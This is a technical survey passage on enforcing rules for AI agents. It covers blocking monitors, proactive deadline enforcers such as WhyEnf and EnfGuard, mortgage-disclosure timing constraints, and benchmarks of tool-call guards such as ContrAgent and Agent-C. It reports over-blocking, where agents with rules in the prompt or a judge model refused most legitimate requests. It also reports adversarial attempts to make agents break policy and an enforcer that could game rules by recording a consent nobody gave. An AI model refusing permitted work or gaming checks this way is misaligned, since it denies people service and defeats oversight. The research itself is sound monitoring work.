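To enforce the ban on late revised estimates, the monitor has to block any revised estimate after the Closing Disclosure has gone out, and block the Closing Disclosure for the rest of any day on which a revised estimate went out.

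Two rules with almost the same wording can differ in whether a monitor can enforce them by blocking actions. The regulation requires the Loan Estimate to go out "not later than the seventh business day before consummation". Although this is worded like a deadline, a monitor can enforce it because it can postpone the closing. But if a law firm's agent must file documents at least seven days before a court hearing, a blocking monitor cannot guarantee that the agent files on time, because the firm's software cannot postpone the hearing.

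A monitor that enforces a waiting period also depends on events it cannot cause. If the software never records that the lender added a prepayment penalty, the monitor will not restart the three-day wait and will let the loan close too early.

Schneider notes that monitors working together enforce all their rules, so a lender can use a separate monitor for each rule. However, the monitors may then block an action that a deadline requires. In the earlier conflict over an interest rate fixed late, a monitor correctly blocks the revised Loan Estimate, but it cannot send the corrected Closing Disclosure that may be due instead.

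### Stopping the agent early

A monitor cannot prevent a missed deadline by stopping the agent before the time runs out, because this blocks every further action, including the one the rule requires. Suppose a Loan Estimate is due on Thursday and the agent has not sent it by that afternoon. If the monitor stops the agent then, the borrower will still have no estimate at the end of the day.

In the formal model, the monitor may have no chance to stop the system, because it can intervene only when a controllable event is about to happen, and an idle agent proposes none. Under the delivery rule that Basin and colleagues use, a system that stops before the deadline is excused. Stopping the agent would not excuse a lender under the mortgage rule, because the duty belongs to the lender whether or not its agent is running.

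The monitor could also try to prevent the obligation from arising. Requests are controllable in Basin and colleagues' example, so a monitor that refused every request would never allow a late delivery. This would be sound but not transparent, because it would also block requests that could have been met on time. Schneider notes more generally that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original, but may forbid actions the original allows.

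This approach is more useful when the agent creates the obligation itself. If an agent tries to promise a customer a call by five o'clock, a monitor can block the promise unless the agent has already scheduled the call. Requiring the agent to schedule before it promises is an ordering rule, so blocking can enforce it. Whether the call then takes place depends on the scheduler.

The mortgage rule has an exception for applications that the borrower withdraws or the lender cannot approve. An agent that is running late can't decline an application just to escape the deadline, because the lender must genuinely find that it cannot approve the application. A monitor that can only block actions can't decline it either, because declining is an action. According to the CFPB, a lender that uses this exception but later closes the loan on the original terms has not complied. A monitor can prevent that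 breach by blocking the closing.

Missing actions are also a problem outside regulated procedures. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) found that, for each of the two models whose runs it examined, the safety risks came mainly from necessary steps the agent had not taken. In one case, an agent had to add a "remember me" option to Rdiffweb, a web application for managing backups. It did not add a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie still worked after it should have expired. Blocking the agent's edits could have kept the faulty feature out but could not have added the missing check.

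### Enforcers that change the trace

Some enforcers can do more than stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compare four types, each of which reads the actions a program attempts and decides which actions actually happen:

| Enforcer | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Stop the program | Stops a program that tries to open a forbidden file |
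| Suppression automaton | Stop the program or drop single actions | Drops a login without authentication and waits for one with it |
| Insertion automaton | Stop the program or add actions | Adds "show ticket to driver" when a passenger boards a cable car without having shown one |
| Edit automaton | Drop and add actions | Holds back the taking of apples until payment follows, then releases both |

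A monitor that refuses a call and lets the agent continue is a suppression automaton. How much it helps to suppress or insert actions, rather than only halt the agent, depends on how strictly one defines transparency. The strict definition requires the monitor to pass on each action of a compliant run unchanged before it considers the next. Under this definition, all four types of monitor (truncation, suppression, insertion and edit automata) can enforce only safety properties if the agent may attempt any sequence of actions.

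Some rules, such as "every refund must be followed by a confirmation", can be broken by one action and repaired by a later one. The session might end right after the refund, so the enforcer has to intervene when the agent proposes it. If it blocks the refund and the agent then sends the confirmation, the enforcer has altered a run that would have complied. If it lets the refund through and the confirmation never comes, it has allowed a violation.

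The looser version requires only that a compliant run has the same effect after editing. This permits the cable-car example, where showing a ticket twice does no harm. On the same principle, an enforcer for an agent could send a customer an extra notice if a duplicate is harmless, but it could not safely issue a refund that the agent might also issue. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker recommend the strict version for interactive programs that need the result of each action before they continue. Agents usually work this way, since the result of one call helps determine the next.

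Deadlines seem to require an enforcer that can insert actions, but in this model it can do so only in response to an action that the program attempts. If an agent does nothing until Thursday night, the enforcer has no chance to insert the Loan Estimate. It would also need clock ticks as input, so that it could act before the last one. Even then, Ligatti and colleagues point out, it may not finish the work in time or may lack something the action requires, such as a password.

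Basin and colleagues add that models of this kind treat every action as controllable. These models therefore leave out the fact that nobody can drop or delay a clock tick, which is what makes deadlines difficult to enforce.

### Obligations without a time limit

Some rules require an action but set no deadline for it. These rules are not safety properties, but an edit automaton can enforce some of them by withholding actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) give the example of a program that must eventually perform an audit if it does anything at all. The enforcer withholds each action but reports to the program that the action succeeded. When the program performs the audit, the enforcer releases all the actions at once. If the program never performs the audit, nothing happens outside the program, so the rule is not broken.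 Databases use a similar method to ensure that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all.

This method can release actions only when the whole trace so far complies. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, but always opens a new file before closing the previous one. Every file gets closed, but at least one is always open, so the enforcer can never release the actions. A lender that always has some application waiting for an estimate would face the same problem if a single enforcer held back the actions for all its loans.

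Holding actions back is also impractical for most agents. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because the recipient can only answer an email that was really sent. They also exclude actions whose effect depends on when they happen. Holding back a Loan Estimate until a later step, for example, could itself cause a missed deadline.

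ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' program, therefore lets the actions through and checks for unfinished obligations at the end of the session. Before recording any failures, it sends the agent a list of these obligations, such as a refund's missing confirmation, with a request to complete them. The agent still has to make any missing calls itself.

ContrAgent can also enforce a stricter kind of rule, which requires the agent's next action to be a particular call. As soon as the triggering event occurs, ContrAgent instructs the agent to make that call and rejects any other. This limit counts the agent's actions instead of seconds, like the step limit that Schneider showed to be enforceable. But the agent can still make no call, and if the session then ends, ContrAgent records a failure instead of counting the stop as compliance.

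A check at the end of the session works well for a refund that the agent handles in one conversation, but less well for a procedure that lasts several days. If a mortgage application arrives on Monday and the session ends that evening, the check would report a missing estimate that is not due until Thursday. If the agent ignores that report, there may be no session running on Thursday in which to repeat it.

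## How can a deadline be met rather than only detected as missed?

In Kekatos and colleagues' medical-evacuation simulation, a blocking monitor can refuse a launch that comes more than an hour after an urgent casualty is reported, but the casualty then stays on the ground. Meeting the deadline requires a proactive enforcer, a program that can itself order the launch before the hour is up.

### Acting as time passes

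*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, describes WhyEnf, a proactive enforcer released in 2024. It reads rules in metric first-order temporal logic, the language with time windows and variables. The operator specifies which actions WhyEnf can suppress, cause or only observe. For the mortgage agent, it might suppress fees and closings, cause a Loan Estimate to be sent, and only observe the arrival of an application.

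The enforcer can issue commands at three kinds of moment:

- Before the system takes a suppressable action, it reports the action and waits. The enforcer may suppress the action, cause others, or both.
- After the system reports any other action, the enforcer may cause a further action in response.
- Just before each clock tick, the enforcer may cause actions even if the system has done nothing.

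To meet a deadline, the enforcer must be able to cause actions. Like a blocking monitor, it cannot stop the clock, but it can take the required action before the tick that would make that action late. EnfPoly, an earlier tool presented in *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022), can also cause actions, but only in response to something the system does.

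Before enforcing a policy, WhyEnf checks whether its powers are sufficient. A deadline passes this check if it has a finite time limit and the enforcer can cause the required action. If a policy fails, the check can suggest which actions the enforcer would need to suppress or cause. No algorithm can decide enforceability for every formula in this logic, so the check is conservative and may reject a policy that some enforcer could handle.

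Within a policy, WhyEnf can either cause or suppress each kind of action, but not both. It would therefore reject a policy containing both mortgage rules on revised Loan Estimates, because meeting the deadline requires causing them to be sent and the ban on sending them after the Closing Disclosure requires suppressing them. Hublet and colleagues list support for this case as a possible extension.

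### One deadline, day by day

Hublet and colleagues trace their algorithm on a rule based on the right to erasure in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. When a user asks for the deletion of an item of data, the system must delete it within 30 days:

`always (deletion_request(d) → eventually(≤30d) delete(d))`

In the example, a user makes such a request on day 10, and the system then does nothing until day 50. The enforcer can cause deletions but can only observe requests.

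| Day | Event | Time left to delete the item | Enforcer's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | User requests deletion | 30 days | None |
| 11 | None | 29 days | None |
| 39 | None | 1 day | None |
| 40 | None | 0 days | Delete the item |
| 41 | None | Obligation met | None |
| 50 | System uses a different item | Obligation met | None |

On day 10, the rule does not yet hold because there is a request without a deletion. The enforcer could delete the item immediately, but the rule allows it to wait, so it stores an obligation to delete the item within 30 days. Before each tick, it calculates how much time remains. On day 40, no time remains and the item must be deleted before the day ends to satisfy the rule, so the enforcer issues the delete command and removes the obligation. If the system had deleted the item itself on day 20, the enforcer would have removed the obligation then and never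 issued a command.

The enforcer waits until the last moment, so it never interferes with a system that would have complied by itself. But if a command fails on day 40, there is no time for another attempt. An operator can set a limit of 28 days instead, but this causes some unnecessary deletions on day 38.

The command must also take effect before the tick. Hublet and colleagues therefore require the following, with worst-case times throughout:

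interval between ticks > system's time + 2 × time for one message + enforcer's time

If the system needs 5 seconds to report its actions and carry out the enforcer's commands, a message takes half a second each way, and the enforcer needs a tenth of a second, the ticks must be more than 6.1 seconds apart. An ordinary function that sends a finished document can meet such a limit, but a command that starts a language model to write the document may not, because it is hard to bound how long the model will take.

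### Policies, logs and speeds

Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on seven GDPR rules and a log of 5,630 events that a real system recorded over 515 days. WhyEnf could enforce six of the rules. It could not enforce the seventh, which requires the system to eventually use all the data it collects, because it could neither force the system to use data nor prevent it from collecting data. Another rule requires the eventual deletion of all collected data but sets no time limit, so WhyEnf can enforce only a stricter version with a limit that the operator chooses.

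The researchers had no access to the original system, so they replayed its log at up to 51 million times the recorded speed. At 400,000 times, WhyEnf kept up on all six rules, averaging 51 events per second and taking at most 96 milliseconds to respond. For the 30-day deletion rule alone, it handled about 630 events per second and took at most 19 milliseconds to respond.

Its successor, EnfGuard, appeared in 2025 in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* by Hublet, Lima and colleagues. It adds support for calculations, for counts and sums over groups of events, and for named definitions that other parts of a policy can reuse. It can also call functions that the operator writes in Python. EnfGuard supports all 39 policies in six benchmarks, while WhyEnf supports 17 and EnfPoly supports 7. The benchmarks include the GDPR log, data-usage rules from a Nokia phone-data project, rules for a large distributed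 computing platform, and synthetic logs for fraud and outlier detection.

EnfGuard kept up with the replayed logs on all but one of the 39 policies. It handled from 20 to 200 events per second when a policy involved frequent sums or many caused actions, and from over 1,000 to 14,000 when policies were simpler. Its longest response time was below 20 milliseconds for most policies. The table compares the two tools on four GDPR policies, at the fastest replay each could follow:

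| Policy | WhyEnf: events per second | WhyEnf: longest response | EnfGuard: events per second | EnfGuard: longest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use data only with consent or another legal ground | 101 | 30 ms | 1,619 | 2 ms |
| Delete data within 30 days of a request | 3,238 | 1 ms | 3,238 | 2 ms |
| Tell third parties about a deletion request within 30 days | 405 | 15 ms | 1,619 | 2 ms |
| Largest policy in the set | 25 | 110 ms | 810 | 3 ms |

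Either tool could keep up with an agent that makes a few tool calls per minute. But replaying a log cannot test whether a command succeeds, because no database had to carry out the deletion commands that WhyEnf issued.

### Preparing early and releasing late

The idea of acting just before a violation becomes unavoidable comes from Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt's *In the Nick of Time* (2016). Its policies are dynamic condition response (DCR) processes, in which some relations between actions make one action a precondition for another, and others make an action due within a set time. The current state of the process lists all pending obligations.

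This helps when the missing step needs preparation. For example, if a Loan Estimate cannot go out until the lender's pricing system has supplied a rate, an enforcer that tracks only the final deadline might not detect the missing rate until the last moment. The 2016 algorithm computes a whole sequence of actions that meets the obligations about to fall due. It derives these actions from the policy, so policy authors do not have to list them. It uses actions the system can already perform, so it prevents the violation instead of compensating for it. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) apply the same principles to finite automata as well. Unlike WhyEnf's formulas, neither kind of policy has variables, so a lender would need a separate copy of the actions for each loan.

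Among related work, Hublet and colleagues mention enforcers by Pinisetty, Falcone and others that delay an action until its timing complies with the rule. If an agent proposes a closing on day 5 and the waiting period ends on day 7, such an enforcer would hold the proposal and carry it out on day 7, so the agent would not have to try again. If no later time would comply, some of these enforcers drop the action.

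Delaying an action is therefore a convenient way to enforce a waiting period, but it cannot make the action happen before the agent proposes it. If the agent never proposes the Loan Estimate, the enforcer has nothing to release. The enforcer should also recheck the rule before it releases an action, since a new prepayment penalty may have restarted the waiting period.

### Checking in advance whether the limits fit together

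A proactive enforcer that handles one deadline at a time can follow every rule about a document and still delay a loan until the borrower's rate offer has expired. Suppose an application arrives on day 0, the estimate is due within 3 days, the loan may close no earlier than 7 days after the estimate, and the rate offer expires on day 9, with all days counted equally. If the enforcer waits until the last moment and sends the estimate on day 3, the loan can close no earlier than day 10, one day after the offer expires.

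To find such problems beforehand, a program can treat the times as variables. Let A be the day of the application, E the day of the estimate and C the day of the closing. Each rule limits the difference between two of them, so it is called a difference constraint:

- The estimate comes within 3 days: E − A ≤ 3
- The estimate does not come before the application: A − E ≤ 0
- The closing comes at least 7 days after the estimate: E − C ≤ −7
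- The closing comes by day 9: C − A ≤ 9

Adding the last two gives E − A ≤ 2, so the estimate is due by day 2, even though that day appears in no rule. The lender should give the enforcer this effective deadline as the limit.

When there are more rules, effective deadlines are easier to find with a graph. Each variable becomes a point, and a constraint y − x ≤ w becomes an arrow from x to y with length w. Adding constraints together corresponds to following arrows in sequence, so the shortest route from A to E gives the tightest limit on the estimate. The direct arrow has length 3, but the route through the closing is shorter, with length 9 − 7 = 2.

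If the offer expires on day 6 instead, no schedule works. The loop from A to C to E and back to A then has length 6 − 7 + 0 = −1. Adding the three constraints along it cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is false. A loop with negative length is called a negative cycle, and a set of difference constraints has a solution exactly when its graph has no negative cycles.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm tests for this. It gives every point the value 0, then goes through the arrows repeatedly. Whenever the value at the start of an arrow plus its length is less than the value at its end, it lowers the end to that sum. With three points, the values must stop changing by the third round unless there is a negative cycle. This table takes the arrows in the order of the constraints above:

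| After round | A, E, C if the offer expires on day 9 | A, E, C if it expires on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −7, 0 | 0, −7, 0 |
| 2 | −7, −7, 0 | −7, −7, −1 |
| 3 | −7, −7, 0 | −7, −8, −1 |

For day 9, the values settle. Adding 7 to each gives a valid schedule, with the application and the estimate on day 0 and the closing on day 7. For day 6, the value of E still falls in the third round, and the values would keep falling forever.

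The program should run the test again after each event. If the estimate goes out on day 1, the closing must be on day 8 or 9. If the borrower is considering an offer that expires on day 6, the program can warn the lender before anyone accepts it. The lender could also forbid its agent to accept any offer that fails the test, and use a blocking monitor to enforce the rule.

*Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (2024) resolves a similar conflict the same way. In its example, a person who holds a resource must release it within 15 minutes after another party requests it, but may not release it during a high-priority transaction. A third rule removes the conflict by forbidding anyone to start such a transaction while a request is pending.

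When a rule has alternatives, the program has to test each possible course of events separately, and the number of combinations can grow quickly. For example, an estimate is not due if the borrower withdraws or the lender declines. DCR processes allow a more general check. *Contracts for Cross-organizational Workflows as Timed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (Hildebrandt, Mukkamala and colleagues, 2013) shows that deadlines can leave a process stuck, and that software can look for states where this happens by translating a finite process into a finite set of states and transitions.

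### Steps of uncertain length

The test above assumes that the lender can choose when each event happens, within the limits, but often it can't. Suppose preparing the estimate takes one or two days, and nobody knows which until the work is done. If the estimate is due by day 2, the only safe start is day 0. The ordinary test gives day 1 as the latest start because it assumes the lender can choose to finish in one day. If the work could take up to three days, the ordinary test would still find a schedule, although no start would guarantee meeting the deadline.

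Waiting to schedule a step until an earlier one finishes sometimes helps to meet a deadline. Suppose an appraisal takes two to five days, and the closing must follow it by one to three days. If the appraisal ends on day 2, the closing must fall between days 3 and 5. If it ends on day 5, the closing must fall between days 6 and 8. No date fixed in advance works in both cases, but a lender can always comply by setting the date after the appraisal ends. Constraints are called dynamically controllable if some strategy always satisfies them using only the durations observed so far. Efficient algorithms can test for this too.

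An agent's own working time is one of these uncertain durations, and agents forecast it poorly, so an enforcer should not rely on the agent's estimate of when it will finish. It is safer to calculate how late a fallback with a known maximum duration can start and still meet the deadline, then switch to it at that time if the agent has not finished.

### When the missing step needs judgement

Deleting a record requires no judgement, but preparing a Loan Estimate does, because its figures must be given in good faith. Temporal logic does not capture this difference. If a rule requires the lender to send an estimate with some cost figure, any number satisfies it, and WhyEnf's published algorithm fills in zero. An operator could instead have EnfGuard call a function that calculates the cost, but somebody has to decide whether the function's figures are good enough.

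Designers must also choose carefully which actions an enforcer can cause. In *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025) point out that an enforcer could satisfy a rule requiring consent by recording a consent that nobody gave, so they never let it cause consent. For the same reason, a mortgage enforcer must not be able to record a borrower's intent to proceed. It should not be able to decline applications either, or it could meet every Loan Estimate deadline by declining any application whose estimate would otherwise be late.

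When the enforcer cannot properly take the missing step, it has four main fallbacks:

| Fallback | What the enforcer can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Send a standard notice | The notice goes out on time | That the notice satisfies the rule |
| Call a person | The alert goes out with a set time left | That the person acts |
| Hand over to a simpler system | A result by the deadline, if the inputs are there and the system has a known maximum running time | That the result is as good as the agent's |
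| Ask for more time | The request goes out before the deadline | That the other side agrees |

These guarantees also assume that the mail server, the alert system and the enforcer itself are working.

A standard notice is enough if the rule only requires an acknowledgement. A bank could automatically confirm that it has received a complaint, but the confirmation would not count as an answer. Similarly, a letter saying that the Loan Estimate is on its way would not count as a Loan Estimate.

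A person can supply the missing judgement but needs time for it. If the office closes at 5 p.m. on the last day and a loan officer may need four hours, the enforcer has to send the alert by 1 p.m. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that does part of this. When AgenticRei permits an action that creates a duty, such as notifying the head of security after installing software, it records the duty with a deadline, leaves the agent to fulfil it, and alerts someone if the agent does not. The recorded deadline should be earlier than the legal one, because an alert sent after the legal deadline can only report a violation.

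A simpler system could calculate the estimate from the lender's fee schedule. If this never takes more than ten minutes, the enforcer can wait for the loan officer until 4:50 p.m. and then hand the task to the simpler system. The enforcer could also have that system prepare a draft on the first day that only needs to be sent. The lender's staff still exercise judgement when they approve the fee schedule and the system, long before the deadline.

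Asking for more time works only where somebody has the power to grant it. A customer can agree to a later delivery, and a court may extend a filing date. But the emergency waiver in the mortgage rules covers only the waiting periods, not the Loan Estimate deadline. Where an extension is possible, the request must be made early enough to leave time for another fallback if it is refused.

### Tests on language-model agents

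No published test of WhyEnf or EnfGuard involves a language-model agent. Basin, Hublet and colleagues report using their enforcement tools in web applications with at most 15 milliseconds of overhead. A newer library connects EnfGuard to ordinary Python programs by intercepting chosen actions and replacing them according to the enforcer's output. Many agents' tools are Python functions, so the same method could probably work for them.

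Work on robots comes somewhat closer to getting deadlines met. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) passes each obligation to the robot and relies on the robot's planner to turn it into tasks. The enforcer's rule language allows time limits on obligations, but the prototype does not implement them.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) reports the nearest test on a language model. Its program, AgentGuardUtil, calculates which tool calls an in-car assistant still has to make. One policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20 percent open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the driver's window is 25 percent open, the passenger's is fully open and the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, AgentGuardUtil sends the two missing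 calls back to the model, which must add them to its plan. After a limited number of revisions, the program releases the plan even if calls are still missing, so it does not guarantee that they happen.

Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each, using Claude Opus 4.8. It succeeded on all three attempts in 16 tasks, one more than the organisers' baseline, and at least once in 24 tasks, compared with 20 for the baseline. Each attempt used 362,000 tokens, compared with the baseline's 82,000, and each turn took 19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2. The system contains 25 other checks and a second model that reviews some of the findings, so the effect of calculating missing calls can't be separated from theirs. The obligations in this test had no deadlines, and the program could act only when the assistant was already preparing a reply.

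## How do monitors check an agent's tool calls, and how well do they work?

Researchers have tested blocking monitors on language-model agents far more often than proactive enforcers. In these tests, the best monitors stop nearly every forbidden request while the agent still completes most of the permitted ones. One study reports perfect compliance, but this means only that the agent followed the rules as the researchers wrote them, not that it finished its task.

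### One refused call

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues presented in September 2026, checks each tool call before the tool runs. In one of their examples, an agent needs approval before it issues a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. Suppose the agent has the approval and proposes a refund of $50. ContrAgent then takes these steps:

1. It provisionally adds the call to the trace and updates its counters, such as the number of refunds so far.
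2. It evaluates the rule's predicates, which are simple tests of the call and the session. "The agent calls the refund tool" is true, and "the amount is at most $42" is false.
3. It advances the rule's automaton with these values. The approval came first, so that part of the rule holds, but the amount violates the rule permanently.
4. It refuses the call, removes it from the trace and resets the counters, so the refused refund does not count towards a limit on the number of refunds.
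5. It sends the model a message with the rule's identifier, a short explanation and, where possible, a replacement call or the step that has to come first.

The model receives this message instead of the tool's result. It can then propose another call, such as a refund of $42, which goes through the same check.

By default, ContrAgent refuses a call that breaks a rule, but whoever writes the rule can instead have ContrAgent redirect the call to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a person. ContrAgent also checks each tool's result before the agent sees it and can withhold the result, but this does not undo what the tool has already done.

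These checks don't use a language model, so they are fast and always produce the same result for the same trace. In tests on SOPBench, the benchmark of customer-service procedures, ContrAgent had 38 to 65 rules to check at each call, and the median check took about 0.1 milliseconds.

### Monitor, prompt or second model

In the SOPBench test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many legitimate customers. The test also covered ContrAgent and a second language model that judged every call. The agent attempted 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

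| Set-up | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests handled correctly | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model stopped forbidden requests as well as the monitor did, but it also prevented the agent from completing most of the permitted ones. This error, called over-blocking, can't be detected by a test that measures only safety. ContrAgent was also the fastest of the three, because it doesn't lengthen the prompt or call another model. Without any rules, the median task took 1.96 seconds.

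With ContrAgent, the agent did not start refusing more permitted requests as procedures gained conditions, unlike the prompted agent. Each cell below gives the share of permitted requests completed, followed by the share of forbidden requests handled correctly:

| Conditions | No rules given | Rules in the prompt | Second model | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93% / 79% | 87% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 78% / 100% |
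| 3–4 | 82% / 44% | 62% / 98% | 26% / 98% | 77% / 100% |
| 5–6 | 84% / 29% | 73% / 83% | 12% / 100% | 86% / 100% |
| 7–9 | 90% / 10% | 48% / 90% | 12% / 100% | 83% / 92% |
| 10 or more | 100% / 0% | 18% / 84% | 6% / 96% | 100% / 100% |

For procedures with one or two conditions, the prompt worked better than the monitor: it was equally safe and let the agent complete more permitted requests. The monitor did better on procedures with three or more conditions.

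Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With the rules in its prompt, this agent handled 45 percent of forbidden requests correctly, compared with 94 percent for the stronger model. With ContrAgent the figure stayed at 98 percent, since the check does not depend on the agent's model. However, the share of permitted requests that the monitored agent completed fell from 90 to 68 percent, because a monitor can stop an agent from breaking rules but can't make it more capable.

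### Why models make poor judges

A model that judges another agent's trace may misread a single event, or it may recognise every event but lose track of how they relate over time. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents a system called TRAC that separates recognising events from tracking them over time. At each step, a labeler, which can be a small language model, lists the rule's propositions that are true. Ordinary code then updates the rule's formula by progression, the rewriting method that ContrAgent also uses.

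One of their examples is the rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. The labeler only has to identify invoices and payments. The code tracks each unpaid invoice, whether the payment comes at the next step or hundreds of steps later. This division of work also suits rules about free text, such as greeting a customer warmly before discussing anything else. ContrAgent's pattern tests would handle such rules poorly.

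Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with models acting as judges on logs from three simulated environments, in which agents delivered packages by truck, cooked meals and ran science experiments. The judges read the log and the rules in English and had to find every violation. Small labelers combined with TRAC matched or beat the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving some judges a correct list of the true propositions at every step did not reliably improve their results, so their main weakness was in reasoning about time.

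The correct answers in this comparison came from running TRAC itself with perfect labels. That is reasonable if each formula means the same as its English rule, but the test could not detect a wrong formula.

A second experiment used artificial logs of unrelated events, so that the models could not rely on the order in which events usually happen. For the simple rule "A happens, and B happens at some later step", the smaller models began to make more mistakes when A and B were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy approached chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. Frontier models handled the simple rule well but showed the same decline on a more complex one. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, and as each step contained more facts. The models had no tools, and a model that could write and run a small program to check the log might do much better.

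TRAC can also try to prevent violations. It samples how the agent might continue over the next three steps and estimates the risk that a rule will be broken. If the risk is too high, it uses one of three remedies:

- choosing the least risky of five alternative outputs
- reminding the agent of the rule it is about to break
- replacing the output with one from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules

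In every combination of model and environment, at least one remedy reduced violations, and the agents' task performance did not fall significantly. However, some violations remained, and sampling possible futures requires extra model calls at every step. TRAC's prediction should therefore be used alongside refusing calls rather than in place of it.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

ContrAgent checks a call after the model has finished writing it. Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, works while the model is generating the call. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from possible tokens with different probabilities. If the result breaks a rule, Agent-C can delete part of the text and let the model choose again.

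The model writes the name of the tool and then its arguments. Agent-C checks the type of each argument as soon as it is written, for example that an amount is a number. If the type is wrong, Agent-C makes the model rewrite only that argument. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up any further facts that the rules require, adds the call to the trace, and runs a logic solver to check whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C deletes the call and the model writes another. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's input instead.

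Agent-C can look up facts in the tools' databases, so it can apply rules that depend on information missing from the earlier calls. In one test, a customer had paid by credit card but demanded a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt and still tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, Claude refused the request and passed the case to a human.

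Agent-C works differently with closed models, whose providers do not reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens. It lets the model write the whole call, discards the call if it breaks a rule, and prompts the model again with the full input. Both versions apply the same rules. Kamath and colleagues compared them on τ-bench's retail tasks, using the open model Qwen3-8B. Regenerating whole calls increased the number of discarded tokens from 18 to 257 each time the agent ran the model, and the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule fell from 42.1 to 36.5 percent.

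On closed models, Agent-C raised compliance to 100 percent in every group of tasks:

| Model | Tasks | Compliance without Agent-C | Completed in compliance without Agent-C | Completed in compliance with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

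In this study, average compliance rose with Agent-C from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. These averages include 34 adversarial tasks, in which a user tries to get the agent to break the policy. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in only 23.5 percent of the adversarial retail tasks, which lowers its average considerably.

Task success also rose with Agent-C, from 66.1 to 69.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0 to 64.3 percent for GPT-5. However, an agent that reached the right outcome by breaking a rule got no credit, so the figures do not show whether Agent-C helped agents reach the right outcome more often.

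### AgentSpec and DynaGuard

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two earlier guards. One is a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun describe in *AgentSpec* (2025). Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a financial transaction (the trigger) and the amount is above a limit (the condition), the program asks the user to confirm it (the response). The other, DynaGuard, is a language model trained to judge whether an agent follows a policy written in English. The table shows results for the open model Qwen3-32B on ordinary, non-adversarial tasks:

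| Guard | Retail: compliance | Retail: completed in compliance | Airline: compliance | Airline: completed in compliance | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 s |

In retail, DynaGuard doubled the compliance rate, but the agent completed far fewer tasks than it did with no guard. DynaGuard also allowed serious violations, including letting the agent cancel another customer's reservation in an adversarial task. AgentSpec did better, and in the airline domain its agent completed slightly more tasks than Agent-C's. But about a fifth of AgentSpec's airline runs broke a rule, in some cases because it failed to enforce restrictions on cancelling flights.

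Tasks took 44 percent longer with Agent-C than with no guard. DynaGuard was slower still and needed more memory, because it runs a second model. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves, so AgentSpec's results may partly reflect how well they used a competing system's language.

A second comparison comes from Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*. They tested guards on MANTRA, their own benchmark of written manuals, and counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded on all five attempts. These are the results for agents running on Gemma 4:

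| Guard | Company operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| MENTOR | 72% | 40% |

Progent uses a model to write new restrictions as the session proceeds, and ordinary code then applies them. In company operations, the agent did worse with either DynaGuard or Progent than with no guard. In retail, the gains from the three older guards were within the margin of error.

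### When the agent stalls

Anand and colleagues attribute the weak results of the older guards largely to what happens after a refusal. An agent that learns only that its call was forbidden may keep proposing the same call. The ContrAgent tests found a milder problem in the healthcare domain of SOPBench, where the monitored agent completed 83 percent of permitted requests, compared with 90 percent when it had no rules. Xiao and colleagues traced the difference to runs in which the agent didn't try again after a refusal, although it was free to.

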